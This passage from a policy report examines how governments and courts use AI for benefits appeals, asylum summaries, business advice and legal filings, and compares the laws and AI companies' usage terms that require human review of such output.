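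But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool and that the agency would start using it in the coming weeks. The agency may have run an earlier trial, or officials may have described test results as if referees were already relying on the drafts. In either case, the 2025 figures are poor evidence about live use. The 99.99% figure is especially hard to believe because the contract with Google required only 90%.

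The time saved depends heavily on how long the referee spends checking the draft. Stanfield put this at three to five minutes in 2025, while an agency spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes in 2026. Before the tool, a ruling took three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. With five minutes for the draft and 30 for the check, the agency would still save 145 minutes on an average appeal. But Stanfield said a very simple ruling could take 15 minutes to write by hand, and that ruling might take 20 minutes longer with the tool.

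Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the objection that the state will save money only if the review is "very cursory". This objection seems wrong for long hearings, given the arithmetic above, but is about right for short ones.

Nevada's referees attend the hearings, which gives them a big advantage over the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had nothing to check a suggestion against. If the draft says that the worker never objected to a pay cut, the referee may remember the worker describing arguing with the manager about it.

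A referee who has heard the case may still miss some of the tool's errors. When the agency tested it on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both problems are fixed. A referee can look up a citation in a minute or two, but an omitted payslip is harder to notice, because the draft can read well without it and the referee may not remember it after a five-hour hearing.

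A 90% success rate also leaves referees many errors to catch. Nevada had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding in summer 2024. If one draft in ten were wrong, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts, and referees who caught half of them would still sign 500. Whether that is better or worse than before depends on how often referees made mistakes on their own. The award entry includes a table of results but gives neither that earlier error rate nor the share of drafts that referees changed.

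The 90% figure depends on state workers' judgment, because the contract counts a draft as correct when they judge it correct. If the workers tend to defer to the draft, the tool's measured accuracy goes up.

Critics mostly expect the review to weaken with time. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," state senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the consultant Bryan Driscoll in the same publication, argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process built for speed, second-guessing a $2.6 million system the director has championed. Driscoll compares Nevada with health insurers whose doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. The comparison is unfair to referees, who have sat through the hearing and have at least ten minutes, but his point about workload is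 good. The caseworkers in Los Angeles followed many of the chatbot's wrong suggestions even though nobody pressed them to agree with it.

Driscoll also objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that a model drafted the ruling. A claimant who knew might check whether the draft had missed a document. The agency plans to have a committee meet quarterly once the system is live to look for invented material and bias, according to Gizmodo. These meetings could catch a repeated mistake, though up to three months of rulings might go out first.

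### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners learn the city's rules. Nobody checked its answers before users saw them.

Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY checked the answers of New York City's AI chatbot instead. In 2024, they found that it told landlords they could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it also told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

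At a panel discussion, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small businesses, brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

The city kept the chatbot running. It corrected some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and added a notice telling users not to treat the responses "as legal or professional advice". DeonticBench has much the same warning, but it makes less sense here, because the city built the chatbot to tell people what the law required of them.

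The warning also went to the landlord, although the tenant had more to lose. A landlord who followed the answer about vouchers might have faced a complaint, but the tenant would have lost the flat, probably without knowing that a chatbot was involved. This was still self-help, since the landlord was asking about their own business.

New York City kept its chatbot running for almost two years after the first critical reports, then ended it because of a budget gap. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and posted a note that its "beta test has ended".

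The city still uses AI in other ways. The city was supposed to have an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. In July there was money for six staff but no sign of the office, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Summaries for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, which runs the UK's immigration system, published more about its tools than Nevada or New York did. In 2024 it tried out two of them on asylum claims. One summarises the applicant's interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. Caseworkers still make the decision, and the Home Office says they can't base it on the tools alone.

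The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers with and without each of two AI tools, one that summarises transcripts and one that searches policy. Caseworkers with summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, and the policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool.

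The finding about quality covers only summaries that had already passed one human review. Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. If the Home Office dropped this check, caseworkers would receive about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000, and the pilot does not show how many they would notice. If it kept the check, it would have to subtract the specialists' time from the 23 minutes.

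Caseworkers would also find it fairly hard to notice a fault. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. In the debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, law students could click on a quotation and see the page. An asylum caseworker who wondered whether the summary had left something out would have to read the transcript, which the summary was meant to make less necessary.

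The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers about the summaries, and none felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, since people who rely too much on a tool often don't know it. The time saving suggests some influence. If caseworkers finished the transcript in two-thirds of the time, they may have read parts of it less closely. But they may also have found what they needed faster, and the evaluation can't distinguish between the two.

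The pilots were small, the caseworkers recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices for their availability. The Home Office recommended fuller evaluation after any wider release. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, the policy search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. When asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring the tools, the minister, Norris (2026), repeated in *Asylum* that caseworkers can't use the summaries to decide a claim.

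A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, disputes that the Home Office's AI tools are mere aids. It argues that they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising existing material, which could give applicants grounds to challenge decisions. But applicants would first have to find out that the tools were used in their cases, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that the Home Office doesn't tell them.

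### Invented citations in court

Unlike benefits offices, courts have an extra reviewer in the opposing party, which has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. This is how mistakes in a London housing case became public.

Frederick Ayinde was homeless, and Haringey council had decided he wasn't in priority need of housing. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, went to court to get him somewhere to stay while he challenged that decision. His barrister's written argument cited five rulings that didn't exist. It also misstated the Housing Act by saying that a council must house someone during a review, when the Act only allows it to.

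The council's lawyers couldn't find the rulings and asked for copies. The law centre sent none and played the problem down as minor citation errors. In April 2025, a High Court judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

A more senior panel of the High Court considered the case that June, together with another involving false citations. The barrister denied having used AI to write the argument. The panel concluded that she had either used AI and not told the truth about it or deliberately included fake rulings. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

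The panel said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work.

Anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered in a few minutes that the five rulings were not in it. The argument still reached the court, even though the professionals responsible for it had the training, authority and means to correct it, which is more than many reviewers have.

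American judges describe the duty in similar terms. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). One state's new court rule requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

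Lawyers have a duty to check their citations whether or not they use AI. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked them properly but said generative AI hadn't written that part. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court didn't settle where the citations came from. It struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. The client lost those arguments because of the lawyer's mistake.

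### How many invented citations there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier it had 712, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

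The total has more than tripled, but new cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mostly credits better models. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions take time to reach the database. The 2026 figures and the earlier 712 add up to 2,102, so more than 200 of the cases in the total were probably older ones he found late.

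Charlotin doesn't think 2,334 cases is a lot, all things considered. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A case gets into the database only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it. Invented rulings are also the easiest errors to notice. Hicks points out that AI can produce arguments that hurt the client without anyone noticing, and a judge who rejects a weak argument has no reason to mention AI.

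Some counts of AI incidents are too broad because they include unconfirmed cases. Newsroom America reports that another tracker listed the Nebraska case as an AI incident even though the court had made no such finding. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's collection, states that its 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases. Recent additions include two immigration cases and a Scottish tax dispute.

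About 64% of Lee's entries involve people without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers or their staff. The figures don't include how many filings each group made, so they can't show whether lawyers check more carefully. But the 18% does show that citations can go unchecked even when a professional is involved.

### What goes unreported

Reports of success and failure come from different sources. Reporters exposed problems with New York's chatbot, and opposing lawyers exposed the false citations in Ayinde's case, while the most favorable account of Nevada's tool is the agency's own award entry. A referee who corrects a bad draft doesn't make the news, and neither does one who signs a bad draft if the claimant gives up. These cases therefore show how review can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

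*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), the Nuffield Foundation's July review, looked for better evidence in the UK and found very little. It identified 45 tools in use or in development in administrative, civil and family justice, only a small minority of which had a published evaluation. None of the studies it found examined how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

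In one of the few visible examples, a tax tribunal judge in September 2025 became the first judge in England and Wales to confirm in a published decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot summarised the parties' documents, and he made all the evaluative judgements himself. Because he disclosed this, the parties can compare the decision with what they submitted, which an asylum applicant can't do without knowing that a summary exists. But disclosure may also have a drawback, as Sargeant cites evidence that even limited help from AI can make the public see tribunals as less fair and less respectful.

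Official guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that tested whether the oversight was effective or could last. The Home Office asked caseworkers whether a tool had influenced them, but caseworkers can't report errors they never noticed. It could instead give caseworkers summaries containing known mistakes, using closed cases so that no applicant is at risk, and count how many mistakes they catch.

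## Laws and company terms that require human review

Nevada's referees must still approve each draft ruling, and Home Office caseworkers still decide asylum claims. An agency short of money might prefer to remove the human reviewer, but several laws and AI companies' terms of sale would prevent some agencies from doing so. These rules describe the reviewer in some detail, but none requires agencies to count the errors their reviewers catch.

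| Law | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Agencies and companies that handle personal data in the EU | In force since 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems, with related duties for users | Starts December 2, 2027 for benefits, migration and justice | National regulators |
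| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Deadline to comply passed on April 3, 2026 | The White House budget office and the agencies themselves |
| US merit-staffing rules | States that run federally funded benefits | In force | Federal agencies, which can withhold money |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of decision tools who do business in Colorado | Starts January 1, 2027 | The state attorney general |
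| California's rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses | Start January 1, 2027 | The state privacy agency and attorney general |

### When a person's part in a decision is real

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit or a residence permit clearly has such an effect. An agency can automate such a decision if a statute authorises it and protects the person's interests. A company can do so if it needs the decision for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must let the person get a human involved and contest the result.

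Germany uses the exception for tax. Its tax code lets tax offices issue assessments without an official's involvement unless something about the case calls for it. Taxpayers can have an official review their return by writing in a free-text box on it, and the software that picks out risky returns must also send officials a random sample. If Alice filed in Germany and wasn't sure how to treat her son's move, she could get a person to look at her return by explaining the move in the box. This safeguard takes little effort, but it only helps people who know they have a problem.

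The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could have a clerk approve every decision without examining it. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole with guidance they finished in 2018. Under that guidance, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked at what reviewers actually do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but Uber argued that its staff made the decisions. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications they had and nobody had talked to the drivers first.

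The most important ruling for model-written drafts concerns Schufa, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank refused someone a loan after getting a score from Schufa, which argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither firm would have been responsible under Article 22 of the GDPR.

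The same month, Austria's highest administrative court applied this reasoning to software that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the employment service made the final decision on what support each person got. The court held that this wasn't enough if the scores largely determined those decisions, and it sent the case back to a lower court to find out whether they did.

By the same logic, a model's draft refusal could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always sign the model's drafts. The Court of Justice gave no percentage, so an agency can't know exactly what approval rate is too high. But an agency that records how often its caseworkers change drafts, and why, will have a much better defence than one that only has their signatures.

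Data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue for compensation. Each country decides whether regulators may fine its own public bodies.

The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions if they tell people, let them object and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as religion, politics and sexuality. Asylum claims contain a lot of this data, so asylum decisions would be much harder to automate than decisions about parking permits.

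### The EU AI Act arrives late

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what the reviewer did in a particular case, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the tool. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. An agency that uses the system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

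The high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Ordinary tax assessments and private landlords' choice of tenants aren't on the list.

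Under the act, a system in a listed area isn't high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A supplier of interview summaries like the Home Office's would surely try to use this exemption. It's debatable whether the exemption should apply, because leaving a beating in custody out of a summary can determine the outcome of an asylum claim.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. That law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the areas above.

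The rules were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for the technical standards that suppliers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for effective oversight. Once the rules apply, regulators will be able to fine companies that break them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

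### Federal agencies grade their own tools

In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) set the current rules for federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used to decide benefit claims, control access to public housing, detect benefit fraud, set penalties for that fraud, or assess the risk posed by people who seek to enter or stay in the country. Tax is not listed, though the general definition could cover a tool that decides what a taxpayer owes.

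Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions and write an impact assessment, which someone who didn't help develop the tool must review. It must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memo is vague about the reviewer's role, requiring oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". DeonticBench's phrase "appropriate human oversight" is about as vague.

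Under the memo, unlike many rules, a tool can rightly be considered high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the testing by adding a caseworker. But the agency can argue that the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis for the decision and the tool is only an input. Agencies decide this themselves, although an official who decides that a tool on the list of those presumed to be high-impact isn't high-impact must explain why in writing.

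The memo exempts small, short pilot programs if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary. An agency that neither complies nor gets a waiver must stop using the tool.

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet risk management requirements for high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies had done by then. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and pulled back four others. The Labor Department listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's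 Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

Three of the most relevant departments had posted no update: Homeland Security, which handles immigration applications; Justice, which runs the immigration courts; and Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid. They may have complied since, or complied without publishing it, but outsiders rely mainly on publication to check. A claimant generally can't sue an agency for ignoring a White House memo.

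### Why a state employee has to decide

The memo doesn't bind the states, which handle most of the benefit claims discussed so far. States run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid largely with federal money. As a condition of that money, agencies must hire staff on merit, through fair competition, and protect them from political pressure. Federal law requires that these employees certify who is eligible for food assistance. The Labor Department has long taken a similar view of unemployment claims, so a state can hire a contractor to answer phones but not to decide who gets paid.

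Congress wrote these merit-staffing rules with patronage and contractors in mind, but on the natural reading they also bar a language model from making the determination, because a model isn't a public employee hired on merit. A state that wants to use one must still have a person decide. Federal agencies can enforce the rules by withholding administrative funds.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and his co-authors argue that merit staffing protects claimants but also blocks useful tools. It protects claimants because a civil servant who approves a lot of claims in a recession doesn't lose a bonus for it and is hard to fire. A vendor on a contract to cut costs has different incentives, and so might the people who set up the vendor's model.

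Merit staffing rules also prevent software from approving simple claims. Suppose a claimant lost her job when a factory closed, the employer confirms it, and the state already has her wage records. Software could approve her claim in a minute, but she has to wait for an employee to do it, even though nobody disputes anything and a mistake would be in her favour. In spring 2020, when millions of people claimed at once, Congress temporarily relaxed the rules so that states could bring in temporary staff and rehire retirees, but it didn't let them automate the decisions.

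Uncertainty about what the rules allow probably blocks more tools than the rules themselves do. A model that suggests questions, like the one in the Colorado trial, should be allowed because it leaves the decision with the adjudicator. It is less clear whether a model may sort claims into "approve" and "look closer", since an employee who approves the whole first pile unread has hardly made a determination. A cautious state lawyer could reasonably advise against buying such a model.

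Merit staffing does not guarantee a careful decision either. In 2006 Indiana signed a contract for IBM and its partners to take over much of the work on welfare applications. State employees still made the final eligibility decisions, but they worked from files that someone else had assembled. Many people lost benefits because of documents that the system had mislaid or never clearly requested. The state cancelled the contract in 2009. Employees today could be in the same position if a language model prepares their files.

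### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law comes closest to describing the reviewer that the research in this area would recommend. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those on public benefits, jobs, credit and insurance. The reviewer must:

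- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the review
- know enough about the tool to understand its purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output
- not simply defer to that output

The Los Angeles caseworkers would have failed on the second point because they had no sources to consult, but the law students with the bank records would have passed.

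But the review happens only after someone receives a bad decision and requests a review, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That makes it an appeal, with all the weaknesses of appeals, rather than human review in the sense used here.

The law also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, and systems that only provide information. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that explains eviction law, or a summary tool that leaves out a payslip without warning. It's also unclear whether a state agency is a person "doing business in Colorado", even though public benefits are on the law's list.

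People who are denied a benefit will not be able to sue under Colorado's law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give violators 60 days to fix a problem, if it can be fixed, before taking action. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes these limits and the exemptions for many of the industries most likely to use such tools.

In October 2026 the detailed rules were still in draft, and the attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The AI company xAI has also sued. According to Chambers and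 Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until a federal court rules on xAI's request to block it, so little may change on January 1.

California's rules start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*) but have a very different threshold. They apply to larger businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore don't cover a landlord company that employs such a person, whereas Colorado's can cover a company even if it has a diligent reviewer.

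California's approach gives companies a reason to hire a real reviewer, but also to describe whoever they have as one. Because it covers only businesses, it does not help a Californian whose county denies their food assistance claim.

### What the AI companies demand of their customers

An agency or charity that uses a commercial model also accepts the model company's usage policy. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

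| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a person | Tools that give others advice requiring a licence; automated high-stakes actions | Advice to individuals and decisions about them in 11 areas | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights |
| Who the person must be | A licensed professional for advice; unspecified for actions | Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one | Unspecified |
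| What the person must do | Have "appropriate involvement" in advice; review actions | Review the output before it takes effect, with authority to change it | Supervise |
| Whether the customer must disclose the use of AI in a decision | No general duty | Yes | No general duty |

OpenAI's rule on advice used to be broader. The October 2025 version barred "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts. If a tenant asked ChatGPT about her own eviction, the wording left it unclear who was providing the advice, and only the tenant had agreed to follow the policy.

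The new version settles this by barring customers from "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. The tenant therefore doesn't violate the terms, but a housing website that builds an eviction helper on GPT-6 does unless it involves a lawyer. The website also can't imply that the helper is a lawyer. New York's amended chatbot bill would prohibit roughly the same thing.

It is unclear how much the lawyer must do, since "appropriate involvement" could mean reading every answer, checking a sample, or approving the script once a year. The rule also depends on which work requires a licence. Most US states let anyone prepare tax returns for a fee, so a tax helper might need no professional at all, while the eviction helper needs a lawyer. Nothing suggests that tax errors are so much less harmful than eviction errors.

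OpenAI's other rule requires human review of automated high-stakes steps in areas such as housing, law, migration and essential government services. The October 2025 policy, which Practice Source reproduced, referred to high-stakes decisions, while the new one refers to actions, including transactions and submissions. The change matters now that models work as agents, because an agent that files an appeal by itself may use up the claimant's only chance to appeal, even though it hasn't decided the case.

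Anthropic's requirements are the most detailed. Five of its 11 areas apply directly to the cases discussed here: legal advice and documents, personal finance (including tax advice and returns), housing, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication (including immigration). The other six are medicine, credit, insurance, employment, education and access to healthcare. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of whatever the customer delivers or decides, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved.

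Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed seven areas, with no separate entry for benefits or immigration, and required review by a "qualified professional". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to output that reaches consumers, not dealings between businesses. The current policy accepts a qualified person, so an experienced benefits adjudicator without a law degree can do the review. That seems sensible, since the adjudicator probably knows more about pay cuts in Colorado than most lawyers do.

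The exclusions matter as much as the list. A customer needs no reviewer to have Claude:

- explain the law in general, without applying it to someone's circumstances
- help a person understand advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given them
- do internal research, drafting or summarising that isn't itself the final recommendation
- carry out a decision that a person has made, or apply a fixed rule that leaves no room for judgment

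Some of these exclusions have unclear boundaries. If Dela Torre had asked Claude what her lawyer's letter meant, the second exclusion would have covered her question. Asking whether the lawyer was wrong would be a request for new advice, and people move from one question to the other within a sentence.

The third exception would cover asylum summaries like the Home Office's, at least while a caseworker makes the decision. The policy therefore wouldn't require the review in which specialists removed 9% of those summaries. The fourth exception makes sense for a tax program that experts have tested, but an agency could also invoke it for a fixed rule like the one behind Michigan's false fraud findings.

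OpenAI and Anthropic can also agree to different terms with particular customers. Anthropic does so only for certain government customers, which could include a benefits agency. If such an agency refuses someone's claim, that person therefore can't tell from the public policy what review the agency's contract requires.

### Skipping review when the answer is yes

Where the law allows, Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person. These decisions are paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs a reviewer.

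The exemption is consistent with the earlier calculation that reviewing refusals was worth the cost and reviewing approvals wasn't. It would let an agency pay clear claims at once and have its reviewers concentrate on refusals. It doesn't cover asylum grants, tax refunds or tenancy approvals, though a mistaken approval in those cases also usually does the applicant little harm. Perhaps Anthropic was considering the harm to others, or just wanted to begin with a narrow exemption.

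One problem with treating an approval as safe is that the model may have the wrong amount for a full award. Suppose it awards $300 a week to a claimant who should get $400. The letter looks like good news, so nobody reviews it, and after ten weeks she has lost $1,000. A reduced award isn't wholly favorable under the policy's terms, but software can't flag the reduction without the correct amount. An agency that uses the exemption should therefore compute the amount with ordinary, tested software.

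Exempting approvals from human review can also hurt claimants because agencies take back money they paid by mistake. If the model wrongly approves $400 a week and the agency notices after ten weeks, the claimant may owe $4,000 that she has already spent on rent. In Michigan, the agency treated thousands of people in this position as criminals. The exemption would be safer if the agency promised not to reclaim money it paid through its own unreviewed mistake.

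The other companies' terms cover different decisions. Google restricts only decisions with a "material detrimental impact", so every favorable decision is exempt. OpenAI's terms cover any step that materially affects a person's interests, apparently including favorable ones. Under the public policies, a state could therefore automate benefit awards with Claude or Gemini but not with GPT-6. In practice, merit-staffing rules would stop an American state from automating them with any of the three, at least for food assistance.

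### When the person asking has no reviewer

All of these rules are written for situations where an organisation uses a model to handle someone's case. There is no such organisation when Alice asks a chatbot on her phone what she owes.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't protect someone who asks a chatbot for advice, because the chatbot's answer isn't a decision about that person. The AI Act's benefit, migration and justice categories cover tools for authorities and courts. Colorado's law exempts systems that only provide information. The rule on advice in OpenAI's usage policy now applies only to people who build tools for others. It doesn't bind OpenAI itself, although many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users get tailored advice from it without a lawyer or accountant involved.

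Anthropic's policy is less clear on this point. It applies to individuals who use the Claude app, and it requires a qualified person to review tax advice "before it is delivered" to someone who might rely on it. The sensible reading is that this duty falls on people who use Claude to advise others, which again leaves Alice without a reviewer. Read literally, the policy would forbid Alice to ask unless she hired an accountant to read the answer before she did, which can't be what Anthropic means.

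OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover personal accounts in most countries outside Europe. They require users to evaluate output for accuracy, "using human review as appropriate", and forbid them to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. But people who need to ask a question often can't reliably evaluate the answer.

The same terms contain a stricter rule. Users must not use output about a person in any way that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, such as to make decisions about their housing, insurance or legal affairs. A landlord therefore can't use a personal ChatGPT account to choose tenants, even if the landlord checks the output carefully. A caseworker who pastes a claim into a personal account also breaks the rule, although the agency could do much the same through a business account with a reviewer.

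The clause could also apply to Alice herself, since her tax return will certainly have a material impact on her. Its examples are about decisions that someone else makes, so OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to forbid her from acting on an answer about herself, though it didn't state this exception and easily could have.

The gap can steer people from a safer unreviewed answer to a riskier one. Suppose a tenants' charity builds a helpline on Claude, loads it with the state's housing code and sets it to request missing facts before answering. Because the charity is advising individuals, a qualified person must read every answer. At 1,000 questions a week and ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time staff. If the charity can't afford them, its tenants will use a general chatbot instead, which may have no information on the state's notice periods.

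The companies could narrow the gap without having a person review every chat. For example, they could let a charity start with general information and refer only the cases with a court date to a lawyer. They could also have their own chatbots ask for the court date.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

The companies' written policies allow serious penalties. Anthropic can warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or cut them off. OpenAI can withdraw access and lets customers appeal. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse, notifies the user, and may restrict the account after repeated violations. Losing access would seriously harm a business that depends on one model.

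There is very little public evidence that any company has punished a customer for leaving out human review. None of the companies' policies reports how often that happens. The examples of misuse on Google's help page include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get around its safety protections, but not benefits decisions made without human review.

The human review requirement is also hard to enforce. Anthropic can detect that a customer is generating a thousand refusal letters a week, but not whether a caseworker reads them before sending them. To find out, it would have to ask for records, such as how long reviewers spend on each letter and how many they change. It could include a right to such records in its larger contracts, but its public policies don't require customers to keep them.

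A refused claimant is not a party to the contract between the agency and the AI company. She can report a problem, but she usually can't make either of them follow the contract. The company's terms are weaker in this respect than the GDPR, which lets her go to a regulator or a court.

### Whether the terms only shift the blame

Many lawyers think these terms exist to protect the companies. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's 2025 change was meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* also describes the change as an attempt to limit liability, and notes that the tools would keep working as before.

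Suppose ChatGPT overlooks Alice's son and she overpays by $1,924. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. That is $100 on the free version and $240 if she pays $20 a month. She would first have to show, in arbitration or a small claims court, that OpenAI owed her anything, despite having agreed not to rely on the answer. Some states limit such clauses, but most people with a four-figure loss won't hire a lawyer to check whether theirs does.

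Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, suggested to Bloomberg Government that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms. He expected the 2025 wording to hurt mainly people who represent themselves and would keep asking legal questions anyway. The November 2026 version removes most of that worry because it drops the wording that arguably forbade them from asking. If OpenAI had wanted only to shift as much blame as possible onto users, it would have kept the old wording.

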